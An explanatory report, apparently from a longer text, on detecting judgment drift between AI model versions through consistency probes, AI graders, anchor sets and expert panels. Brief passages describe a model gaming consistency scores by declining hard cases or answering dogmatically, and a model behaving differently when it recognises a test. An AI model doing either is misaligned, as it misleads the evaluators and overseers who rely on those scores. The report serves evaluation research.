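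Transitivity matters when a council ranks sites two at a time. If a version prefers the warehouse to the mill, the mill to the garage and the garage to the warehouse, whoever sets the order of the comparisons can decide which site wins. AI graders can produce such cycles, and simple tests may miss them. Andrews cites an experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods and scored above 0.997 on an index where 1 means perfectly consistent, but adds that using more goods and budgets would make the test more demanding.

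### The violation rate and how to compare it

The violation rate is the fraction of probes whose answers conflict. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) calls this the "failure rate".

Sampling noise alone produces violations. Suppose the flood wall has no effect on either version, and the office asks each question once. The old version, which approves the warehouse in 70% of runs, will approve without the wall and fail to approve with it 21% of the time (0.70 × 0.30). The new version, which approves in 40% of runs, will do so 24% of the time (0.40 × 0.60). With three sites, deciding each comparison by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time.

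As in a paired rerun, the remedy is to repeat each question and compare approval rates. The office runs a null test by putting the identical question in both halves of the probe and counting the "violations". Fluri and colleagues did this for paraphrases by asking the identical question four times, and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) separates noise from lasting incoherence in seven recent models. The probe uses the law of total probability. For the warehouse, the chance of a flood must equal the chance that the river defences fail times the chance of a flood if they fail, plus the chance that they hold times the chance of a flood if they hold. Potash asked for each probability in a separate session, put some of the questions in three wordings, and measured the gap between the two sides of the equation in log-odds.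 (Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.) GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. After Potash removed the variation between wordings, GLM's gap was 0.11, which could be zero, and Gemini's was 0.28. Averaging several answers would therefore fix most of GLM's incoherence but not Gemini's.

To compare two versions, the office runs the same probes on both and counts the cases that only one version fails. Suppose it runs the flood-wall probe on all 100 applications, with enough repeats to keep noise low. The old version fails on 12 and the new version on 20. Both fail on 8 of these, so the new version alone fails on 12 and the old version alone on 4. McNemar's test gives (12 − 4)² / (12 + 4) = 4.0, just above the 3.84 needed for significance. The failure rate has risen by 8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 15.7.

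Both versions also have to be tested under the same conditions. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost disappeared when they put all fourteen questions in one prompt instead of asking them in separate sessions. The reasoning setting may also matter. Andrews cites a 2026 study in which models that used more reasoning broke fewer rules of rational choice, but Potash found no link between the length of a model's reasoning and its coherence.

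The choice of probes can also bias the comparison. Fluri and colleagues tested a small legal classifier that predicts human rights violations. Paraphrasing a random fact in a case rarely changed the classifier's decision, but paraphrasing the fact it weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" decisions. If the office searches for probes that the old version fails and then runs only those on the new version, the new version will look more consistent even if nothing has improved.

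If two versions' violation rates differ by more than noise would explain, that is evidence of judgment drift. Two versions with the same verdict frequencies on every probe question would have the same expected violation rate, so a real difference in rates means those frequencies differ on at least some of the questions. Versions with equal rates may still give different verdicts.

Where correct answers exist, the violation rate also sets a minimum for the number of errors. Twenty failed pairs contain at least 20 wrong answers out of 200, or 10%, and twelve failed pairs contain at least 12, or 6%. The true error rate may be much higher than either minimum, so it could have risen even though the violation rate fell from 20% to 12%.

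### Forecasts from successive models

Fluri and colleagues used probes to compare two models from 2023. They counted a violation as strong if it exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For negation, this means that the probabilities given to a statement and its negation add up to less than 80% or more than 120%.

| Probe | Sets of questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
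|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity over time | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was far more consistent on the first three probes. On the probe based on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, the number of failures fell only from 35 to 30, which could be chance. Greater consistency on one probe also didn't carry over to the others. Prompting GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering reduced its negation violations to 2.9%, but raised its paraphrase violations to 17.3% and its Bayes violations to 68.6%.

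Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended the method to ten rules and measured them all in one unit, the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a version gives a 50% chance that the committee will approve the warehouse and a 60% chance that it won't. A gambler who sells a £1 bet on each outcome at those prices collects £1.10 and pays out £1 whatever happens. For an event with probability *a* and its opposite with probability *b*, their measure is:

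V = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)]

V is zero when *a* and *b* add up to 1. For 50% and 60%, it is about 0.01, the threshold Paleka and colleagues use for a violation. For 89% and 1%, it is about 0.06. Both sums miss 100% by ten points, but V is more sensitive to errors near certainty.

By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini broke the negation rule on 58% of the pairs drawn from prediction markets. GPT-4's rate was 10.9%, but the earlier threshold was about twice as lenient and the questions were different. Violation rates from separate studies can't show whether a later model is less consistent.

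Paleka and colleagues also compared consistency with accuracy, measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (0 or 1). The relationship varied by consistency rule. For the rule that the chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance of both, violations correlated with worse Brier scores at 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, respectively. Paleka and colleagues note that part of the relationship may arise because better models are better at both tasks.

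Consistency can also reveal differences between models that accuracy misses. Andrews and Sarkar compared fifteen models, including three versions of Claude Opus, on the same share forecasts. Of the 105 pairs, 101 differed significantly in consistency and only 32 in Brier score.

### Two studies of legal questions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, used the simplest probe, asking the same question again. They took 500 US federal appeals cases in which one judge had dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and change the names so that the models being tested would not recognise the case. They then put each case 20 times to each of three models at temperature zero, and called a model unstable on a case if its 20 answers did not all favour the same party.

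Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. o1, which runs only at temperature 1, was tested on 50 of the cases and was unstable on 14. All four models date from 2024 and are several generations old, so these results don't describe current models.

The percentages also depend on the number of calls. If a model favours one party in 98% of runs and the other in 2%, 20 calls will show the inconsistency about a third of the time, and 100 calls about 87% of the time. In many cases, nearly all of GPT-4o's runs agreed with each other, as did Gemini's, so more calls would probably have raised both models' percentages. A fair comparison of two versions needs the same number of calls for each.

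A legal expert read pairs of answers in which one model had reached opposite conclusions on the same case. None of the analyses was unsound, but the model had weighed the arguments or interests differently each time. In one case, the outcome depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech went further than necessary, and all three models sometimes answered yes and sometimes no.

Claude was the most stable model, but it did not agree with the courts most often. It sided with the actual winner in 52.9% of its answers, compared with 53.9% for GPT-4o, which was unstable on four times as many cases, and 46.4% for Gemini. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme give a margin of error of about one point, but this treats 20 answers to one case as 20 separate cases. With 500 independent cases, the margin is roughly four points, so none of the three models is clearly different from chance.

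Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, varied the format instead. They asked models whether the policy covered the loss in 138 short disputes based on real insurance contracts, such as whether a satnav counts as a car "accessory". They put each question in nine forms, for example by reversing "yes or no", adding a negation, asking whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offering lettered options. The fifteen models were also old, ranging from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 and some Llama 3 models. Most had little or none of the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

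Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict in all nine forms. The standard is demanding because one form asks whether the model disagrees that the person is *not* covered, which confuses people too. GPT-4 was unanimous on only 5 disputes, but at least seven of its nine verdicts matched on 125 of the 138. Leaving out the four most troublesome forms raised unanimity across all models to 33%.

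The study also shows why a set of probes needs negations and reversed options. In the plain yes-or-no form, three models gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes. Such a model would pass any test that only paraphrased the question. But a model that always answered "yes", or "A" when given options, would find the person covered in five of the nine forms and not covered in the other four. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes.

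### A consistent version can still give bad advice

There is good evidence that unstable answers are more likely to be wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, altered finance questions in ten ways and tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. About 6% of answers were wrong when a model's answers mostly agreed across the altered versions, compared with about 34% when they did not. Potash found that larger gaps in a model's probabilities correlated with larger errors in all seven models, with coefficients between 0.40 and 0.62.

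But most of the errors in the finance test were consistent. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) came from the group with high agreement, and in 78% of those the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. Comparing the two models would also have missed some of these errors, because the models shared 159 consistent errors where chance would predict about 45. The problem may be worse on hard tasks, which often include requests for advice. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that models that repeated the same steps from run to run were usually more accurate, but on hard tasks the pattern reversed for three of the four models.

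Developers can also remove violations without improving the answers. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted GPT-4o mini's answers to satisfy chosen rules. Its answers became more consistent on those rules, but neither their consistency on other rules nor their accuracy reliably improved. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of reconciling related forecasts from GPT-5.1. One baseline, a language model without extra training, eliminated every violation but made the Brier score 4% worse. The paper's own method, a model trained to use the reasoning behind each forecast, removed only 82% to 90% of violations but improved the Brier score by 9%.

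A version can also be perfectly consistent by being dogmatic. If it refuses every planning application, it will never change its verdict because of a paraphrase, a flood wall or an applicant's name. As Andrews and Sarkar point out, a forecaster certain of one absurd outcome, such as every share price rising by exactly 150%, is perfectly coherent. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything would satisfy seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten rules. It would fail both rules for multiplying conditional probabilities, which were among the best predictors of accuracy.

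A version can also improve its score by declining to answer. If the office counts "decline to say" as a verdict, a version that always declines will pass every probe that requires the same verdict twice. If the office leaves those answers out, a version can still improve its score by declining the hard cases. Suppose the old version fails on 12 of 100 applications, and 9 of those failures are among the 30 hardest. A new version that declines those 30 and answers the rest exactly as before will fail on 3 of 70, so its violation rate drops from 12% to about 4%. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a test of models on legal documents, excludes invalid responses from its count of changed answers, so the same effect could arise there.

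The office can guard against both problems by adding probes in which the verdict ought to change. For example, a version that approves a sound building should not approve it after a survey finds it is about to collapse. The office should also publish how often each version approved, refused and declined, next to its violation rate.

Even these additions can't show which of two coherent versions gives better advice. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 political disputes, wording each direct question three ways. When asked whether China's position in the South China Sea is justified, DeepSeek took China's side in all three wordings, while seven of the other models took the opposite side in all three. Two planning models could both have a violation rate of zero even if one approves sites with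 a yearly flood risk below 5% and the other sets the limit at 2%. They would disagree about every application for an otherwise acceptable site with a risk between 2% and 5%.

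## AI graders, and how to tell whether the grader or the model has changed

Most large comparisons of two versions use an AI grader to code the memos, and developers update graders like any other model. If the measured approval rate falls between March and October, the planning model may have become stricter, or the grader may have started coding cautious approvals as refusals.

### From a memo to a verdict

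The office sends the grader one memo at a time with a fixed instruction, for example to reply "approve", "refuse" or, if the memo makes no recommendation, "none". A short program called a parser finds this label in the reply and adds it to the table of verdicts. The instruction can instead ask for a score from 1 to 7, answers to a checklist, or a choice of the better of two memos.

Asking a grader for a label is probably safer than asking for a score. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 graders the same texts under two differently worded instructions. To isolate the effect of the wording, they subtracted the disagreement that appeared when they repeated one instruction. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The reduction was largest when graders rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, roughly three times the next largest.

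In the drift study, Kaplan had Llama 3.3 70B sort replies into categories. When it sorted 600 replies a second time, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. It also agreed with reviewers on 96% of the replies that took a clear position, but that check covered only 60 replies. Another AI model read all of them, and Kaplan read 20. The grader put replies based on a misunderstanding of the question into one of the ordinary categories, so an office should include a label for memos that fit none of the others.

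A grader can give consistent judgments and still be biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 graders on about 541,000 judgments. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, yet their choices depended heavily on which of two answers came first. Raw agreement with people can also make a grader look better than it is. On one benchmark, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

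Graders that compare answers in pairs can also contradict themselves. Gupta and Kumar, in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, found average violation rates of only 0.8% to 4.1%, but 33% to 67% of documents had at least one preference cycle, like the one between the warehouse, the mill and the garage. An office could therefore pick a different winner if it compared each version's memo with a human-written one instead of comparing the two versions directly. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* estimates each grader's reliability from its pairwise choices and gives the more reliable ones more weight. But it extends the Bradley–Terry model, which puts every candidate on a single scale, so it can't represent a genuine cycle.

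### The same answers with a newer grader

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, kept the answers fixed and changed the grader. They tested two upgrade paths: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. They scored each grader against the reference labels of four datasets, and included two graders from other companies for comparison.

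| Dataset | Examples | Smallest Qwen3 | Largest Qwen3 | Best grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (adversarial pairs) | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM (general pairs) | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (human preferences) | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (three-level ratings) | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

The value of an upgrade depended on the dataset. Yang and colleagues ran 18 tests on neighbouring versions, and only two were significant after correction for the number of tests. Both were for the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one on LLMBar and the other on Chatbot Arena. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 points. However, these were McNemar tests, which detect only a net change in accuracy, so many individual judgments may still have changed between releases.

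The parser can also cause false changes. In an experiment where two graders debated, Yang and colleagues found that their parser had recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not read an opening verdict, and they had not logged how often this happened. If a new grader formats its replies differently, a rule like this can change the recorded verdicts even when the new grader's judgments match the old one's.

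*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* tracked how graders scored a frozen set of machine-learning research proposals. Some newer graders were stricter than their predecessors, and others were more lenient. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.33 standard deviations, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73. Gemma 4's average was close to Gemma 3's, but it scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower and strong ones 0.43 higher. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a specific and relevant rationale for each.

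These changes need different remedies. If every score has moved by a similar amount, converting the old scale to the new one can correct the average. If proposals have changed places, no conversion can restore the old order, so the user has to rescore everything with one grader. A grader that gives nearly everything the same score is unsuitable for this rescoring. The paper proposes testing a new grader with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items to find out which problem it has before it scores anything important.

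For a single comparison, the planning office can avoid mistaking a change in the grader for a change in the model by saving every memo and having one grader code both versions' memos in the same session, in mixed order. If the old memos were already coded in March, the October grader should code them again with the new ones, so the March grader doesn't need to be available.

### Noise or an unannounced update?

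A grader's verdicts can also vary when its name, its instruction and the text stay the same. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, planned to use AI graders to predict from partial working whether a solution to an arithmetic problem would be correct. The graders did not meet the reliability requirements the researchers had set in advance. When a grader scored the same candidate solutions again in the same session, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.400, below the required 0.90. When the researchers sent byte-identical requests the next day, agreement was 0.78, below the required 0.99.

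A follow-up suggests that the apparent drift in the next-day figure is noise. Agreement was 0.805 between identical requests on the same day and 0.800 between requests on different days, so waiting a day made almost no difference. Four providers had similar problems, with median agreement between 0.74 and 0.88. The task was also unusually hard, because many candidates were almost tied and the grader had to put ten of them in exact order. Coding a memo as "approve" or "refuse" should be more stable, but the office still needs a same-day null test before it attributes a difference between days to an update.

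The dated GPT-4o snapshot mentioned earlier, which reportedly changed, was also used as a grader. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, GPT-4o chose between answers from an AI agent, which gradually adopted the answering strategies that won. The study measured how far preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another. This "coupling" averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June.

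The evidence that a silent update caused this is weak. The May and June runs went through a reseller's service, not directly to OpenAI. On 27 June, ten new runs on the same snapshot through another service showed strong coupling again, with averages of 1.254 and 1.007 under two variants of the procedure, so an update would have had to be introduced and reversed within weeks. Exact zeros in eight randomised runs could also come from a fault that stopped the agent from learning. In a separate calibration test in the same paper, GPT-4o's results were also zeros, including zero accuracy, and were discarded as a data artefact. The case shows that a result obtained under a dated model name may fail to repeat a month later, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI changed the weights.

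### Li's anchor set and its two running tests

Regrading everything at once isn't practical when a service gives advice all year and its operator monitors the scores as they come in. When the scores fall, the operator has to decide quickly whether the service got worse or the grader got stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell.

Before monitoring begins, the operator sets aside a fixed collection of answers that people have scored. This is the anchor set, and Li's main setup has 200 answers in it. After every fifth new answer from the service, the current grader scores one anchor drawn at random. The service can't affect these old answers, so if their scores move systematically, the grader must have changed. For each anchor, Li computes a gap between the grader's score *y* and the human score *h*, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

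g = (y − h + 1) / 2

A gap of 0.5 means the grader and the human agree. The baseline *q* is the average gap over the whole anchor set at the start.

The operator then needs a test that can run continuously, because repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score would produce too many false alarms. Li found that such a test, applied to a moving window, raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

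Li uses an e-process instead, which works like a gambler's bankroll. The gambler starts with £1 and, before each anchor is scored, bets that the gap will be above its baseline. If the grader hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the bankroll doesn't grow on average. The chance that it will ever reach £20, however long the gambler plays, is then at most 1 in 20. A bankroll that does reach £20 is therefore good evidence of change, and the operator can look at it as often as they like. After *n* anchors, the bankroll is:

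W_n = [1 + λ₁(g₁ − q)] × [1 + λ₂(g₂ − q)] × … × [1 + λ_n(g_n − q)]

Here λ is the size of the bet, which can depend only on earlier results. A second bankroll is used to bet that the gap will fall. If each answer is scored once and the alarm sounds when either bankroll reaches £20, the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%. Suppose a new grader scores every memo 0.1 too high. This raises each gap by 0.05, so with λ = 1 the first bankroll grows by 5% per anchor and passes £20 after 62 anchors. Real gaps vary from one anchor to the next, so detection usually takes longer.

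A separate e-process runs on the service's new answers and bets that their quality has fallen. A cheap grader scores every answer, and the main grader scores a sample of them to correct the cheap one's errors. Li combines the two alarms with a waiting period called the guard window, which is 300 answers in the main setup:

- If neither alarm goes off, nothing has changed.
- If the anchor alarm goes off before the service alarm, or within 300 answers after it, the grader has changed.
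- If the service alarm goes off and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within 300 answers, the service has changed.

Li tested the method on two public datasets, one of assistant answers and one of summaries, with 60 simulated streams per condition. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader and raised most scores slightly, by at most 0.072 on average. The anchors detected the change in 60 of 60 streams of assistant answers and 50 of 60 streams of summaries. The rule never attributed the change to the service, but Li notes that this result is partly built in, since the service alarm responds only to falling scores.

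A stricter grader is harder for the rule to identify because it can set off both alarms. Li told the same model to reserve the top score for flawless work. With a guard window of 50 answers, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the service in 29 of 120 streams of assistant answers, and with a window of 300 it did so in 10. With the longer window, it made no such mistakes on the summaries, because the stricter instruction lowered those scores more and the anchor alarm went off sooner. The rule also needs enough anchors, rescored often enough. In a simulation with 50 anchors, one rescored after every 20 answers, and a short guard window, it attributed a change in the grader to the service in 48 of 60 streams.

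When the grader and the service both change, the rule flags only the grader's change. The operator then has to regrade saved answers to find out whether the service also got worse. The test also tracks only the average gap, so it could miss a change like Gemma 4's, where lower scores for weak items largely offset higher scores for strong ones. Comparing the old and new scores for each anchor would reveal such a change.

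The alarm doesn't depend heavily on the accuracy of the human scores, which helps when there is no answer key. Li subtracts the same scores at the start and later on, so an error in one of them affects both sides equally. The scores mainly make the gap less noisy and show whether the grader has moved toward or away from people's ratings. The planning office's anchors could be old memos labelled by what they recommend, which people can usually agree on even if they disagree about the warehouse.

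Repeating fixed items also makes it possible to separate a grader's strictness from the quality of the answers. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, do this with a model from educational testing. It gives each text a hidden quality θ and each form of the grading instruction its own thresholds β_k and sensitivity α. The probability of a score of at least *k* is:

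P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(θ − β_k)])

They varied the instruction's wording, but the same equation could compare two graders. If both graders score the same memos, θ is the same for both, and a stricter grader has higher thresholds. If the graders score different memos, we can't tell from the equation whether one grader is stricter or its memos are worse.

### What disagreement between graders can prove

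An office with no human labels can still learn about two graders' accuracy by having them code the same memos. If they disagree on 30 of 100 memos, at least one grader is wrong on each of those 30, so at least one has made 15 or more errors and they can't both be more than 85% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) generalises this reasoning. The user sets a required accuracy, and a program checks every number of correct answers of each type that an answer key could contain. If no possible key would let both graders meet the requirement, the program raises an alarm. As long as a valid answer key exists, the alarm is never false, even if the graders tend to make the same errors.

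But the paper's worked example contains a mistake. GPT-4 and a panel of researchers each judged 25 pairs of answers as a win for A, a win for B or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that they can't both have been right on more than half of the items of every type. They could have been if the correct answers were 5 wins for A, 15 wins for B and 5 ties. GPT-4 could then have been right on 4 of the A wins, 10 of the B wins and all 5 ties, and the panel on 4, 15 and 3. The counts do support a weaker alarm, because the two disagreed on 9 pairs, so at least one of them was wrong on 5 or more.

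An alarm doesn't identify which grader is at fault. The method also assumes that a correct label exists, and Corrada-Emmanuel points out that the test itself may be to blame if it has no valid answer key. So the method can be used to check whether a memo recommends approval, but not which of two memos is wiser.

Agreement between graders doesn't prove that they are right, because they often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined how three language models had judged 84 items that a specialised grading model had confidently got wrong. The language models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, against an expected 121. Polling one grader several times is no better. When Yang and colleagues took a majority vote of five answers from the smallest Qwen3 model, its accuracy on LLMBar rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

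### Do a fixed grader's errors cancel?

Kaplan argues that a test for drift doesn't need a very good grader, or even one as capable as the models it grades. A grader that is too lenient will be too lenient with both versions, so subtracting one result from the other should remove the bias.

The argument is easier to check in symbols. For version *v*, let p_v be the true share of memos that recommend approval. Let S_v be the share of those memos that the grader correctly codes as approvals, and F_v the share of all other memos that it wrongly codes as approvals. The measured approval rate is:

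m_v = F_v + (S_v − F_v) × p_v

If the grader has the same S and F for both versions, subtraction gives:

m_new − m_old = (S − F) × (p_new − p_old)

The constant part of the bias cancels, as Kaplan says, but the remaining errors shrink the measured change. With S = 95% and F = 5%, a real fall of 30 points is measured as 27.

This result holds only if the grader stays the same, including its instruction and settings, and can recognise the change in question. The office can keep the grader the same by coding all the memos together. If the grader codes real approvals and other memos as "approve" equally often, S − F is zero and the results will not show any change in the approval rate. Kaplan acknowledges this limit, and adds that no grader can help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

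The premise most likely to fail is that the grader makes the same errors on both versions' memos. The null test, which Kaplan cites as direct support for the claim that these errors cancel out, takes both of its samples from one version. The samples share the same length, tone and habits, so the test can't show how the grader would treat a new version that writes differently.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) identifies two ways a fixed grader's error rates can differ between versions. The grader may respond to a trait particular to one version, such as its style. Or the grader may treat both versions alike on every task, but more of one version's successes may come on tasks where success is harder to recognise. In the planning example, the new version might recommend approval mainly in complicated cases, where the grader often misses the recommendation.

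Suppose both versions recommend approval in 60% of cases, but the new version writes longer memos. For the old version's short memos, S is 95% and F is 5%. The new version discusses the benefits of each scheme at length, even when it recommends refusal, and the grader sometimes misclassifies these refusals as approvals. S rises to 98% and F to 20%. The measured approval rate is 59% for the old version and 66.8% for the new one, so the office would measure a rise of almost 8 points even though the true rate is unchanged. The grader is still right on 93% of all the memos. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) explains that the error in a comparison depends on how much the grader's net error differs between the two sides, not on its overall accuracy.

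Graders differ in how they respond to length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, but longer summaries may also have been better. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 graders. Adding filler isolates the effect of length better because it leaves the content unchanged. Yang and colleagues measured a padding bias of 0.547 in the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 in the MiniMax models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that three graders favoured expanded answers, a Claude model slightly favoured shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. In all these tests, graders judged which answer was better, and length may matter less when the grader only has to find a recommendation. The office can check by padding some of the old version's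 memos with neutral text and coding them again.

A grader from the same family as one version may favor that version. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight graders ranked eight medical answers without knowing who wrote them. Graders placed answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than other graders did. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test, also found that graders were modestly lenient toward their own family, after adjusting for how strict each grader was. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no detectable family preference in three model families after removing differences in quality, so the effect probably depends on the task and the models.

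Two successive versions usually belong to one family, so a grader's preference for that family might raise both scores equally and cancel out. It won't cancel out if the office uses the old version to grade both and that version favours its own answers over the new version's. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* could not separate a preference for the family from a preference for the exact model. A grader from another company avoids this problem, but it is easy to overlook a shared family. Kaplan describes the Llama 3.3 grader as coming from a different family than either model in the study, but one of those models was Llama 3.1.

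**The grader may miss a change in something it can't judge well.** A grader can be much less accurate on some points than on others. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports on a grader that used checklists to decide whether answers contained certain points. The grader wrongly credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked but overlooked only 0.1% of the points they contained. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. If a new model version stopped mentioning the point on one of those five lines, the grader might miss much of the change, but it would detect a similar change on another line almost perfectly.

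A more capable new version can also expose a blind spot in the grader. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they share some of those models' mistakes, and underrate more accurate models. A grader marks a correct answer wrong when it would have got the question wrong itself. If an update makes a model more accurate than its grader, the measured improvement will be too small. This weakens Kaplan's claim that the grader needn't keep up with the model, at least when the grader has to judge whether an answer is right. The claim is more plausible when the grader only has to identify what an answer recommends, which is easier.

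The office can test the premise by having people code a random sample of memos from each version, without knowing which version wrote them. This gives separate estimates of S and F for each version, and the office can then correct each measured rate:

p_v = (m_v − F_v) / (S_v − F_v)

For the long memos, the correction gives (66.8 − 20) / (98 − 20) = 60%, which removes the false rise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction estimated on one model may not suit another, so the new version needs its own sample.

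The human check has to be large if the suspected drift is small. If the grader miscodes about 10% of each version's memos, checking 200 memos per version measures the difference in net error only to within about 6 percentage points. Measuring it to within 2 points would take about 1,900 memos per version. The smaller check is enough for an office looking for a 30-point change. If the office is looking for a 3-point change, it may do better to improve the grader's instruction so that the grader makes fewer errors.

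## What panels of experts can and cannot settle

Almost anyone can find the recommendation in a planning memo, but judging whether a new model version's memo is better than the old version's takes planning expertise, and planning experts often disagree. A panel therefore has to record which experts prefer the new version's advice, as well as how many.

### Running the panel

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that compares AI work with that of professionals in 44 occupations, is a useful model for expert panels. Its task writers needed at least four years' experience and had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz. Experts from the same occupations then ranked pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

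The planning office also needs panellists with different priorities, such as a conservation officer, a housing officer and a flood engineer. If it recruits only its own staff, it will mostly learn whether the new version's judgments match the office's. Before the panellists see any memos, they should answer a questionnaire about trade-offs, such as the highest yearly flood risk they would accept for forty homes.

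For each application, a panellist reads one memo from each version, labelled A and B, in random order. Because a version's answers vary between runs, the office should pick each memo at random from several runs.

Removing the version's name may not hide which version wrote a memo. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. The office can test the blinding by asking panellists at the end which memos they think came from the newer version. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

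The two memos should also have the same layout and a similar length. The simplest way is to give both versions the same template and word limit, but the result then applies only to memos written under those instructions. Editing the memos afterwards avoids that problem but may remove something that matters.

Panellists should rate the facts, the reasoning and the conclusion separately. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly uses separate side-by-side ratings of an argument's logic, rhetoric and dialectic (roughly, how well it deals with the other side). People agree most readily about facts. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI on professional tasks, human raters agreed 99.8% of the time on specific checks, such as whether a computed value was within tolerance. The office can hold back each memo's recommendation until the panellist has rated everything else, so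 that dislike of the conclusion affects the other ratings less.

Panellists should also give written reasons. Patwardhan and colleagues found from their panellists' reasons that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they did not follow instructions. An unexplained preference is easier to dismiss, as happened with the testers' unease before the April 2025 GPT-4o update.

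### Scoring side-by-side preferences

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each version a strength β. In the form used by *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), the probability that someone prefers version *a* to version *b* is:

P(a ≻ b) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(β_a − β_b)])

Suppose 20 panellists each compare 20 pairs of memos and prefer the new version's memo in 232 of the 400 comparisons, or 58%. The difference in strength is ln(232/168), or about 0.32. *3D GameDev Arena* counts a tie as half a win for each side.

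With only two versions, 0.32 gives the same information as 58%. The model becomes useful when the office adds a third source, such as memos by a human planner. If the panel prefers the old version to the planner 60% of the time, the old version scores ln(60/40), or about 0.41, above the planner. The model then predicts that the new version will score 0.32 + 0.41 = 0.73 above the planner and win 67% of comparisons. If the panel instead prefers the planner's memos to the new version's, a single scale of quality does not fit its preferences.

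### Agreement beyond chance

A result of 58% could come from 20 people who can hardly tell the memos apart, or from two groups with firm and opposite views. Krippendorff's alpha measures how far panellists' agreement on individual pairs of memos exceeds chance:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

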